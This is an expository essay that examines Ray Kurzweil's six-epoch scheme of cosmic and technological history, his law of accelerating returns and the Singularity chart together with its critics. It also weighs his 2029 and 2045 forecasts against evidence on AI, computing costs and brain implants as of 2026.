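# Kurzweil's Six Epochs: from physics to a universe that "wakes up"

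## The six epochs and what separates them

Ray Kurzweil divides the past and future of the universe into six epochs, a scheme he proposed in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and restated in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). Kurzweil is an American inventor who led the development of the first software that could read print in any ordinary typeface, and he has made technological forecasts since the 1980s. In the 2005 book, he argues that technological change is accelerating towards what he calls the Singularity, a period he expects around 2045, when change will be so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. The epochs place this forecast in a much longer history, in which the first four run from the first atoms to present-day computers and the last two are predictions.

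Each epoch has its own way of storing and processing information. In Epoch One, physics and chemistry, atoms formed and then bonded into molecules. This epoch interests Kurzweil because atomic structures can hold discrete information, and because carbon, which bonds in four directions, can build intricate three-dimensional molecules. Epoch Two began when carbon compounds formed structures that copied themselves. Life eventually evolved DNA, a digital record of what had worked so far. In Epoch Three, animals evolved nervous systems and brains, which take in information through the senses and store it. Humans went further than other animals by building abstract models of the world, and Epoch Four, technology, began when they combined this ability with a thumb capable of precise work. In Epoch Five, human intelligence merges with its technology. In Epoch Six, the merged intelligence spreads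 out from Earth and reorganises matter and energy to compute.

Kurzweil's figure of the six epochs shows where each one stores information and what development leads to the next. The figure has no dates, but he gives some in his prose, including several in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999).

| Epoch | Information store | Rough date | What starts the next epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atomic structures | From the Big Bang; first atoms a few hundred thousand years later | DNA evolves |
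| 2. Biology | DNA | Several billion years ago; first organisms about 3.4 billion | Brains evolve |
| 3. Brains | Neural patterns | No firm date; first multicellular animals about 700 million years ago | Technology evolves |
| 4. Technology | Hardware and software designs | From the first stone tools to the present | Technology masters the methods of biology, human intelligence included |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | The technology base, with the methods of biology built into it | Expected to open around 2029 | Expanded, mostly nonbiological intelligence spreads through the universe |
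| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe | After the Singularity; no date | None: this is the last epoch |

Epochs One to Four each store information in their own medium. Epoch Five joins two existing media, and Epoch Six extends the result over more matter. The storage medium therefore distinguishes the past epochs from one another much better than it distinguishes the future ones.

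### Information, order and indirection

Kurzweil takes his notion of information from information theory. Information is a sequence of data that means something in a process, such as an organism's DNA code or the bits of a computer program. Noise is a random sequence. Nobody can predict either of them from what came before, but noise has no meaning in any process. A string that alternates 010101 is orderly and therefore predictable, so it carries no information after the first couple of bits.

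Kurzweil defines order as "information that fits a purpose" and measures it by how well the information fits. Order is therefore different from tidiness or quantity of data. Doubling the size of a phone book, he points out, adds data without adding any deeper order. In biological evolution, the purpose is survival. In an evolutionary algorithm, a program that breeds and selects candidate solutions to a problem, the programmer chooses the purpose, such as profit on the stock market or the performance of a jet engine.

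In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil also distinguishes order from complexity. He starts with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's definition of a bit string's complexity as the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. A million bits that repeat one thousand-bit pattern a thousand times can be reduced to little more than a thousand bits. A random string can't be shortened at all, so this definition counts it as highly complex, which seems wrong. Kurzweil therefore replaces every random stretch with a short instruction to put random bits there, and treats arbitrary data such as lists of phone numbers the same way. This change matters for objects like rocks. The atoms in a one-kilogram rock could hold about 10^27 bits, roughly a hundred million billion times the content of the human genetic code, yet the rock's shape and material describe it well enough for most purposes.

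Evolution does not reliably increase complexity, even in this improved sense. Kurzweil's example is the human thumb. A shift in its pivot point added almost nothing to the animal's complexity, but it increased order by allowing a power grip and fine manipulation, which made technology possible.

Kurzweil grants that order is harder to measure than complexity because each situation needs its own measure of success. For technology, he suggests economic success. But if order is measured by survival in Epoch Two and by commercial success in Epoch Four, there is no common scale on which the later epoch has more of it. Bacteria, for example, would score very highly on survival. Kurzweil adds that the objective changed as evolution approached humans, towards outthinking adversaries and manipulating the environment, which makes the comparison even harder. The claim that order rises from epoch to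 epoch seems plausible as a judgement about what is impressive, but Kurzweil has not yet shown it by measurement.

Kurzweil uses the word "indirection" for the link between epochs, in which evolution produces a capability that becomes the means of producing the next stage. This process needs no planner, as the path from DNA to tools illustrates. DNA holds instructions for making proteins and for controlling when cells make them, and a brain grows from those instructions. Kurzweil puts the human genome at about 800 million bytes, or 30 to 100 million after compression, and estimates that the connections and chemical concentrations in a mature brain represent about a hundred million times more information. The brain can hold information that isn't in the genes because they specify only how to grow it, so an animal can learn and remember the way to a waterhole.

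Brains that could imagine a sharper stone, and hands that could make one, then produced tools. Kurzweil observes that the earliest record of toolmaking was the tools themselves, followed by oral tradition, craftsmen's written design logs and eventually computer databases. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later computers worked out many details of their own successors. At each step, the older process produces a maker, which then creates the next product, as when natural selection produced humans and humans designed the axe.

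### Hard cases: physics, cells, language and writing

Kurzweil defines evolution as the creation of patterns of increasing order. Epoch One fits this definition poorly because atoms do not reproduce, no process selects the better ones, and their information serves no purpose. In 1999, Kurzweil said that an evolutionary process needs a "written" record of its achievements to avoid solving the same problems again, but atoms keep no such record.

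The 1999 book contrasts the physical universe with evolution. Three of the universe's great transitions fell within the first billionth of a second, atoms took about 300,000 years, and galaxies took a billion. Kurzweil argued that the universe's important events come further apart because it grows more chaotic, while life and technology speed up because they grow more ordered. Six years later, he made physics the first stage in a figure titled "The Six Epochs of Evolution".

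Kurzweil mentions speculative theories in which many universes arise and most die out or never produce interesting patterns, which would be a kind of selection, but he concedes that it is hard to imagine how to test them. The more defensible reading is that Epoch One supplies the materials and does not itself evolve, except in the loose sense in which any changing thing does. Kurzweil's use of the law of accelerating returns, his claim that evolutionary processes speed up because each stage builds on the last, supports this reading. When he applies the law to the epochs one by one, he begins with self-copying strings of RNA, which he assigns to Epoch Two.

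In Kurzweil's figure, Epoch Two begins with the evolution of DNA, but in his prose life comes first and DNA later. According to his 1999 account, the earliest organisms stored their record in the chemistry of their own bodies. If each epoch is defined by where information is stored, life before DNA has no obvious place. It probably belongs in Epoch Two as an early form, much as stone tools belong in Epoch Four even though people made them long before anyone drew a design.

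Multicellular life is an easier case. Cells began to form larger bodies about 700 million years ago, and the basic body plans of modern animals appeared over the next 130 million years. Organisms changed enormously, but DNA was still the medium that held their plans. Sexual reproduction, which Kurzweil credits with speeding up all biological adaptation, also left the medium unchanged because it shuffles DNA rather than replacing it.

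Language and writing are harder to fit into the scheme. Speech lets information outlive the brain that first held it, and writing moves it out of brains altogether, onto clay or papyrus, which looks much like a new store of information. Kurzweil classifies both as technology. In 1999 he counted art, language and machines together as evolution by other means, arguing that human language changes and accumulates while the dances of bees stay fixed from one generation to the next. In a later talk, printed in *Partisan Review* (2002), he called language "the most important of our technologies". He still considers writing and printing paradigm shifts, meaning changes in the basic method of solving a problem, but he places them within Epoch Four because a new epoch requires a paradigm shift that also adds a level of indirection.

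The answer is consistent, but it makes Epoch Four very wide, and Kurzweil gives no rule for counting levels of indirection. Some of his own figures allow a rough check. He writes that single-celled animals could remember events for seconds and animals with brains for days; primates with culture could pass information down several generations, oral histories lasted hundreds of years, and writing extended this to thousands. By those numbers, writing lengthened memory roughly tenfold, far less than the step from seconds to days or from days to generations. If an epoch is missing from the list, culture is a better candidate than writing, since on this account other primates were learning from their elders before anyone built a machine.

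### Rising order and the second law

A universe of rising order seems to conflict with the second law of thermodynamics, under which entropy, roughly disorder, does not decrease in a system that exchanges nothing with its surroundings. Kurzweil discussed the problem at a symposium on information technology, in remarks published in *Partisan Review* (2000). The critic Edward Rothstein had asked why exponential growth would not eventually reach a limit. Kurzweil replied with the standard example of rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they hit the limits of their environment. He then named two corresponding resources for an evolutionary process: the order it has already built up, which provides tools for the next round, and the chaos around it, which provides variations to choose from.

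On this view, the second law of thermodynamics helps evolution by adding to the chaos from which it draws its options. Kurzweil said that all of life and technology is insignificant next to the entropy of the environment. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent objected that the law was irrelevant to the discussion because it concerns isolated systems, and people and their societies are not isolated. Kurzweil largely conceded, agreeing that the law was not very relevant to the coming century, but he still distinguished between closed and open evolution. Unlike evolution on Earth, which is open, an evolutionary algorithm running inside a computer is closed. It improves quickly and then levels off because its programmers have given it only a limited amount of chaos to work with.

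Stent was right about the physics. Order can increase in one place as long as entropy increases by at least as much elsewhere, and organisms manage this by taking in usable energy, ultimately from sunlight in most cases, and giving off heat. Kurzweil's two resources don't include this energy. The chaos he means, such as mutations and changing conditions, explains where new designs come from, not how a living thing stays organised. His order is also not the opposite of entropy. Nobody could say, for example, whether moving the pivot of a thumb raised or lowered a primate's entropy, so the conflict was never as sharp as he made it sound.

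The reply is weaker for Epoch Six. In 1999 Kurzweil described the universe as a closed system with nothing outside it, so an intelligence that fills the universe has no wider environment to draw on. In 2000 he conceded that the second law matters for the "ultimate destiny" of evolution, and that intelligence might one day organise all matter and energy and run out of chaos. But he thought that point lay far beyond any intelligence people can now conceive of, given the amount of disorder at the quantum level.

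### From 1999 to 2024

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* does not list six epochs, but it contains most of the ideas behind them, including the definition of order and the idea that evolution uses one of its products, humans, to create intelligent machines. Kurzweil organised the book's argument around a "Law of Time and Chaos", under which important events happen further apart as chaos grows and closer together as order grows. Rothstein found this law more startling than the predictions about computers, because it made the pace of change independent of any particular invention.

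Kurzweil wrote of epochs and indirection in 2004, when the website Edge asked its contributors to name a law of their own. His answer, *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, lists the main steps as cells, DNA, a species that makes technology, and a coming hybrid of biological and nonbiological thinking. The list omits physics and the awakening of the universe, which became Epochs One and Six in his book the following year. Those two epochs also fit his definition of evolution least well.

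The 2024 restatement keeps all six epochs in the same order but changes the emphasis. Kurzweil now introduces them by recalling that he had described information as the basis of consciousness, whereas the 2005 passage on the epochs concerns patterns and order and does not mention consciousness. He expands Epoch Four's information storage from hardware and software designs to everything "from papyrus to hard drives", which gives writing a clearer place in it. Both books say that brains gain about one cubic inch of matter every 100,000 years, but the comparison with computers changes from a doubling of capacity roughly every year to a doubling of price-performance about every sixteen months. Kurzweil also describes Epoch Five more concretely, in terms of brain–computer interfaces, and adds the word "computronium" to Epoch Six for matter organised to compute as densely as possible.

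In Big Think's video interview *Ray Kurzweil* (2011), Kurzweil placed the present in "the advanced stage of Epoch 4". In 2024, citing GPT-4 and Gemini as examples of leading AI systems, he wrote that humans are still in the Fourth Epoch, although technology already produces some results that people cannot understand.

Kurzweil's new marker for the end of the Fourth Epoch and the start of the Fifth is an AI passing a valid Turing test, which requires it to converse by text so well that judges cannot tell it from a human. He expects this by 2029. The choice is a little odd, because the test examines a machine by itself, while Epoch Five is supposed to be a merger of humans and machines. He does not expect people to connect the upper layers of their brains to the cloud until the 2030s. The marker makes more sense beside the 2005 figure, in which Epoch Five begins once technology has mastered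 the methods of biology, including human intelligence. A Turing test is a way of checking that condition, which a machine could meet years before people merge with machines.

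## The law of accelerating returns and the chart behind it

Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that paradigm shifts come faster and faster, first in biology and then in technology. The second is that certain measures of information technology, especially the computing power a dollar buys, grow exponentially even though each particular technology eventually stops improving. The first claim spans billions of years and connects the epochs. The second covers little more than a century of machines, so even if it is right, it can't show that the step from DNA to brains followed any regular timetable.

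Both claims rest on the idea that each stage builds on the last. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) adds that success attracts money, which speeds up progress further. In his 2005 book, he estimated that the rate of paradigm shifts was doubling every decade, while the power of information technologies was doubling about every year.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known number comes from the first claim. He expects the twenty-first century to bring about twenty thousand years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. To get this figure, suppose that the rate doubles every decade, and count each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade then counts as 20 years, the second as 40 and the tenth as 10,240:

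10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

If the rate climbs continuously instead, the total is about 14,800 years. Kurzweil seems to have used the first method, since his other figures fit it too. He puts the twentieth century at about 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate, where continuous growth would give 14. When a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil answered that a century of progress would take only 25 calendar years. The first method gives the same figure, with 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and half of the third decade's 80 in the last five years. With continuous growth, it would take about 30 years.

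The forecast depends heavily on the claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and much less on the choice of method. If the rate doubled every twenty years, the century would bring about 900 years of progress rather than 14,800. It is also hard to say what would count as measuring that rate.

### The countdown chart

Kurzweil's broadest evidence for the first claim is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how many years ago an event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten. The events run from the origin of life through mammals, primates and *Homo sapiens* to agriculture, printing and the personal computer. They fall close to a straight diagonal line. Kurzweil counts two billion years between the origin of life and the next event, complex cells,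 and fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

Kurzweil expected people to object that he had picked the events himself, so he plotted fifteen lists together, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points form a thicker band with the same slope. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, made two of the lists. He also collected the whole set and merged its events into 28 "canonical milestones".

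Modis (2012) acknowledges weaknesses in this data in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. Only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. A Nobel laureate supplied one list without dates, so Modis added them. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and some of the data came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Modis also sorted the 302 events into time intervals that widen with age. Older clusters found this way will tend to lie further apart, so part of the regularity in the 28 milestones may come from the sorting.

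If events happened 1 billion, 100 million and 10 million years ago, and so on, the gaps after the first three would be 900 million, 90 million and 9 million years. Each event would be ten times more recent than the one before, and the gap after it would be ten times shorter, so the points would form a straight diagonal line on this chart, running down to whatever date the chart-maker calls "now". If events happened every 100 million years, every gap would be the same and the line would be flat.

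The chart could therefore have come out differently, and Kurzweil is right that it shows events crowding towards the present. But it can't show whether the crowding comes from history itself or from the people who made the lists remembering recent events better.

The line also implies hyperbolic growth rather than the exponential growth Kurzweil describes. The gap between events on the line is a fixed share of the time left before the present, so events come ten times as fast when the present is ten times closer. Growth of this kind reaches infinity at a definite date, while exponential growth has a fixed doubling time and never reaches infinity.

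Exponential and hyperbolic growth differ enormously over long periods. If the rate of progress had always doubled every decade, progress a thousand years ago would have been 2^100, or about 10^30, times slower than today. A paradigm shift that takes one year now would have taken far longer than the age of the universe in the year 1000, yet Kurzweil writes that one took only a century or two at that time. He adds that the acceleration is itself accelerating, which allows for longer doubling times in the past, but the chart doesn't support a steady ten-year doubling. On a hyperbolic curve, a rate that doubled between 2000 and 2010 would have become infinite in 2020.

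Hyperbolic trends can fit real data for a long time before they fail. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended such a curve for world population and found that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and just over eight billion people are alive. Population growth had diverged from the curve decades earlier, and Modis finds that an S-curve fits the twentieth-century figures very closely.

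### Can anyone extend the line?

In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the writer Kevin Drum agreed with most of Kurzweil's book but noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before he was writing. When he extended the line to the previous month, it implied that major inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart. He wrote that the Singularity should therefore be imminent, not forty years away.

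Kevin Kelly, another writer on technology, took this further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006). He argued that a chart of this kind reaches its vertical limit at whatever moment someone draws it. In his example, Benjamin Franklin could have drawn one in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. Franklin had died in 1790, but the example works with anyone. Kelly's mathematics is loose, because he treats the straight line as exponential growth, but his point about the axis is sound, because a scale of "years ago" always has its zero at the present.

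Kurzweil gave both critics much the same answer. In an emailed reply printed by Washington Monthly, he said that nobody can validly extend a log-log plot and that this one shows only that change accelerated in the past. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He said a forecast needs an ordinary time axis and reasons to think the trend won't run out. He also told Kelly that "singularity" refers to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, not to a point of infinity. Smooth growth can still transform the world, as when the internet grew from tens of thousands of machines to tens of millions.

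This reply is correct, but if nobody can extend the line past the present, then the chart called "Countdown to Singularity" is no evidence for a Singularity in 2045. Kurzweil directed both critics to another chart, which does have a linear time axis and shows how long technologies such as the telephone, television and mobile phone took to reach mass use. But how quickly people adopt communication devices is a much narrower matter than how often evolution or technology changes its basic methods.

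### Who chooses the milestones?

In the chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker makes the fullest case that the pattern comes from memory. He uses a game from the critic Chuck Klosterman, in which players name one real person from each century, working backwards. Most people manage the last few centuries easily and then struggle, though plenty happened in the seventh century too. Becker thinks Kurzweil has mistaken our tendency to remember less about earlier centuries for a trend in history.

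Becker also objects that the biological milestones follow the human line, from early animals to mammals, primates and *Homo sapiens*, as if evolution had been aiming at us. This is a problem even if every date is right, because each group on the list is part of the one before it, and smaller groups tend to be younger. Tracing the ancestry of an oak from land plants to flowering plants to oaks would probably also show gaps that narrow towards the present.

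Becker objects that the chart omits gunpowder, Newtonian physics, the germ theory of disease, the periodic table, the railway and the telegraph, and says that none of them fits the pattern. All but gunpowder date from the last 350 years, so adding them would still leave events concentrated in recent times, which weakens his objection. But four of the six date from the nineteenth century. Including them might make the age of steam the busiest period instead of the age of computers, which would be a problem for the view that the pace will keep rising.

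Kurzweil declined Becker's request for an interview. He still generally answers the charge of selective milestones by pointing to the fifteen lists, but these protect only against the quirks of individual list-makers. The compilers were all modern humans looking back from about the same date, and combining their lists doesn't remove a bias they share. Even Modis, who assembled the data, concedes that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the pattern. He recalls a woman who told him to add Facebook because it was "just as important as the Internet", and he wonders whether anyone will have heard of it in a thousand years.

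Memory probably doesn't explain all of the apparent acceleration. Fossils and rocks show that life was microscopic for most of its history, and modern inventions such as the telephone have no forgotten Stone Age equivalents. The number of possible inventors has also grown enormously. So technological change almost certainly has sped up over the long run. The smooth line from the first cells to the web remains doubtful. One test would be to collect histories written in 1800 and 1900 and see whether their milestones cluster near those dates. If they do, much of Kurzweil's line reflects when the observer is writing.

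### Modis's rival forecast

Modis used the same data to argue that change is about to slow down. He holds that natural growth follows an S-curve, because its speed depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much room remains. The standard formula is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. At first the curve looks exponential. By Modis's calculation, the difference reaches 15 per cent only when growth has covered about 13 per cent of the way to the ceiling, so people can easily mistake one for the other.

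To fit a curve to the milestones, Modis had to give each one a size. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumed that all milestones are equally important, which makes the change inversely proportional to that time. So a milestone's size depends entirely on how soon after it the list-maker places the next one. Modis fitted both an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the speed of S-curve growth, and used each to predict dates for the milestones after the internet.

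| Milestone after the internet | Exponential forecast | Logistic (S-curve) forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |

The exponential version grows by a fixed factor from one milestone to the next, so it is hyperbolic in calendar time. Under it, milestones would arrive every six days by 2022, and change would become infinite less than a year later. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported that the exponential milestones, now dated 2008, 2015 and 2018, had not appeared. He took this as confirmation that there will be no Singularity, and still expected the next milestone around 2033.

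Infinite change did not arrive in 2022, but this counts for less against Kurzweil than Modis suggests. Kurzweil had already rejected extending the milestone chart, and Modis had warned in 2012 that the exponential date for the Singularity could easily be off by more than twenty years. Whether milestones are missing is also a matter of judgement. Someone who favoured the exponential could nominate the iPhone (2007), CRISPR gene editing (2012) and the transformer (2017), the design behind today's language models.

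Modis has since changed his list of milestones. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts AI as the latest milestone and puts the next one around 2050. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) dates the AI milestone to 2023, ten years before the earlier logistic forecast, and groups AI with big data and social media.

Modis has also moved older entries. In 2012 he placed the domestication of fire 325,000 years ago, after the emergence of *Homo sapiens*. In 2026 he placed it before that emergence, 700,000 years ago. He acknowledges an "inherent subjectivity" in choosing milestones and says he checked his choices against those of Nobel laureates and other reputable sources. Those checks may make the list more respectable, but they don't provide a rule that would lead two people who disagree about the pace of change to choose the same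 events.

### Computing power across S-curves

The second claim is easier to test because it concerns measurable quantities. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil plots 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century by speed per thousand dollars. They belong to five successive paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth. Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves. Each paradigm levelled off and another took over. In essays he reissued in 2020, Kurzweil explains that engineers shrank vacuum tubes through the 1950s until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, by which time transistors already had a market in portable radios.

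This is also his main defence against Modis. In his 2012 reply to Modis's chapter, Kurzweil objects that car accidents, AIDS deaths and population are not information technologies, and that even the number of transistors on a chip is the wrong measure. He says the right measure is calculations per second per constant dollar, which had shown no slowdown in well over a century. Modis replies that a chain of small S-curves fits inside a larger one, which eventually levels off too. Kurzweil agrees that physics sets a final limit, but he puts it trillions of times above the 2012 level. They therefore disagree mainly about how high the limit is. Even if it is as high as Kurzweil says, five past paradigms do not guarantee that a sixth will arrive on time.

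Kurzweil supports the trend with a small mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. The more people know, the faster they learn, so both quantities grow exponentially. He then lets spending on computers grow exponentially too, which makes the growth rate itself rise. (The general solution he prints for this case is wrong, since it gives an exponent that grows with the square of time. The formula he fits to the data is a true double exponential.)

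The fitted formula can be checked against later figures. In 2001 Kurzweil reported that computing power per dollar had doubled every three years before 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the end of the century. If the formula held, the doubling time would have fallen to about eleven months by 2024. In his 2024 book, he puts it at about sixteen months. If that is the recent rate, growth is still exponential but has slowed, which contradicts the claim that it keeps speeding up. But the figure may be an average over many decades, in which case it does not establish the present rate.

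Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer who co-invented the transistor design used in today's leading chips, told Becker that the cost per transistor has risen in the most recent generations, although the number of transistors in a package is still growing exponentially. Cheaper transistors used to be one of the main reasons the cost of a calculation fell. That cost may still be falling, because designers can get more work out of each transistor.

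Figures on the AI boom can easily mislead here because they often describe total computing capacity. Epoch AI, a research group unrelated to Kurzweil's epochs, reported in October 2026 that the capacity of the AI chips added each quarter was doubling every nine months. That is growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. But a company that spends twice as much can add twice the capacity even if chips don't improve.

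Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives an example from Broadcom, which ships AI processors called TPUs. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the computing power it shipped doubled while the number of chips rose by about 65 per cent. The average chip was therefore only about a fifth more powerful, and most of the increase came from shipping more chips. Without prices, the improvement per chip can't be converted into computing power per dollar.

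The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), whose work Becker cites, found that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort needed to keep up that pace rose eighteen-fold, doubling roughly every ten years. Becker calls this diminishing returns. This is consistent with the exponential trend, and Kurzweil always said that resources would grow. But in his model, steady spending is enough for exponential growth, and rising spending should make growth accelerate. With Moore's law, rising effort only kept the rate constant.

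Kurzweil could fairly answer that transistor counts leave out software. In his reply to Modis, he cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors account for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. The gain is large, but it comes from a single benchmark and doesn't show how much more research the better algorithms required.

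## The two future epochs: merging with machines and filling the universe

Epochs Five and Six both depend on computing power continuing to grow long after today's chips reach their limits. In Epoch Five the new capacity becomes part of human thinking, and in Epoch Six it expands beyond the Solar System. Kurzweil gives dates for the merger and physical quantities for the expansion, so readers can check parts of both.

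### What counts as a merger

In 2005, Kurzweil described the merger as a union of the knowledge in human brains with the speed, capacity and easy sharing of machines. A brain has about a hundred trillion connections, but its signals travel at roughly a hundred metres per second, while signals in a machine can travel about three million times faster. He proposed joining the two with billions of nanobots, robots measured in millionths of a metre, which would sit in the brain's capillaries and interact with neurons. The machine part of a person's thinking would then at least double in power every year, while the biological part stayed the same. If the two started out equal, the machine part would be at least a thousand times more powerful after ten years. The 2024 book adds layers of simulated neurons in the cloud, which would extend the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract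 thought.

According to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, a summary of a podcast from around January 2026, Kurzweil expects that merging with machines will leave people unable to tell whether an idea came from their biological or their computational intelligence. This is probably the clearest test of merger he has given. People who use a smartphone or ask an AI a question don't meet it, because they still know where the answer came from.

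The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that people would survive the process. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes her warning that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you". Kurzweil calls himself a "patternist". The particles in a body change within weeks, and he thinks their pattern is what continues. This is a decent answer to worries about replacing neurons with chips one at a time, but it helps less with enhancement, which is meant to change the pattern. He could reply that adults have outgrown the pattern they had at age two, and nobody thinks the child died. But growing up doesn't enlarge a mind a millionfold, so it's unclear how well that reply applies to enhancement.

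### How Kurzweil arrives at 2045

The date comes from a calculation about hardware, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs from the book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second (cps).
2. The world will by then spend about $10^12 a year on computing, so each year's new machines will add about 10^26 cps.
3. All living human brains together also manage about 10^26 cps.
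4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 cps, and each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil places the Singularity in the mid-2040s because he judges that the changes of the early 2030s will not be profound enough. AI Impacts points out that he gives no clear reason for waiting until the machine intelligence produced each year is a billion times that of all humanity. If each year's new machines merely equalled humanity's intelligence, something disruptive might well happen sooner.

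A bigger problem is that the timetable requires a doubling every five or six months to fit a billionfold gain, or about 30 doublings, between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. That fitted Kurzweil's 2005 model, in which doubling times keep shrinking. But at the sixteen months he gave in 2024, 30 doublings take 40 years, which moves the date to the early 2070s. Higher spending could make up only a little of the difference, because ten times as much money buys just over three doublings.

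Kurzweil has kept the 2045 date for the Singularity but changed how he describes it. In 2024, he wrote that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045". In the podcast, he reportedly defined the Singularity as everyone becoming at least a thousand times more intelligent, and expected this within ten years. These figures measure what individuals gain, not what factories produce, so they aren't strictly comparable with the billion. Still, the 2045 date no longer follows from his original calculation.

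The economist John Quiggin is sceptical for a different reason. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), he compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be twenty years away. The comparison fits the field as a whole, but it doesn't apply to Kurzweil, whose predicted date has stayed at 2045 since 2005.

### Human-level AI by 2029

The 2029 forecast has held up much better. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, Kurzweil recalls that when he made it in 1999, Stanford held a conference about it where the general estimate was a hundred years. A 2018 survey of AI experts gave a date around 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus matched his date, and later moved even earlier. He told Science Friday that AI would probably pass the Turing test before 2029 but that he saw no reason to change the prediction. In the more recent podcast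 he still said 2029, this time for artificial general intelligence, by which he means expertise across thousands of fields. He expected people to be unconvinced in 2026 and everyone to be convinced by 2029.

Whether AI has already passed the Turing test depends on the rules. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) found that judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers told it to adopt a persona. Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on a much harder version, in which each judge interviews each candidate for two hours. He has noted that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, since the ability to solve any mathematical problem instantly would show that it wasn't human.

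Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, addressing more than 370 outstanding problems. He also reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Jack Clark all said during the year that the Singularity had begun. They are arguably right if the word is used as the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge used it in 1993, when he wrote of machines with greater than human intelligence driving progress ever faster. Kurzweil's Singularity also requires people to merge with the machines, which has barely started.

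### Brain implants in late 2026

In *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*, Forlini (2026) counts about 26 people with an implant from Neuralink, Musk's brain-computer interface company, and 15 with one from its rival Synchron. All the Neuralink users have severe disabilities. No brain implant is on the American market, and the head of another company in the field thinks the first clearance might come in three or four years.

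Brain implants help some people who have lost the ability to move or speak. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, moves a cursor by thinking about where it should go. Electrodes in his motor cortex pick up the signals, and a computer interprets them. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that another implant let a man with motor neurone disease communicate with that accuracy over two years of daily use.

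But these implants mainly carry a person's intentions out to a machine. Kurzweil's merger also needs the machine's thoughts to enter the brain in a form it can use as its own. Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* describes a device from the German company Cortec that both stimulates a stroke patient's brain and lets him control a computer. The stimulation is therapy, though, and doesn't teach him anything. The scale is also tiny. Neuralink's implant has about a thousand electrodes, and a brain has some 86 billion neurons.

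Neuralink's growth is weak evidence for Kurzweil's forecast of cloud-connected brains in the 2030s, although he would point to it. The company went from seven patients to 26 in about a year, and at that growth rate it would pass a million in about eight years. But early trials always start from almost nothing, and the number of patients doesn't measure how much information each implant can carry.

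Subsense, a start-up that Kurzweil joined as an adviser in September 2026, is closer to his original idea. Oreskovic (2026) explains in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that the company wants people to inhale nanoparticles, which a cap with magnetic coils would use to read and stimulate neurons. Subsense is still experimenting on mice.

AI has advanced further than brain implants for a reason Kurzweil did not foresee. In 2005 he expected both to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and he thought that within two decades researchers would understand in detail how all its regions work, which they still don't. Engineers built today's AI mostly by training large networks on text and other data, without first working out how the brain works. This produced capable machines but not the knowledge needed to connect them to a person's thoughts.

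### Machines that never merge

If AI surpasses people at everything by 2029 but almost nobody ever gets an implant, the Fifth Epoch will not have begun by Kurzweil's 2024 definition, in which it "is brain–computer interfaces". It arguably will have begun by the looser condition in his 2005 figure, which is mastery of the methods of biology.

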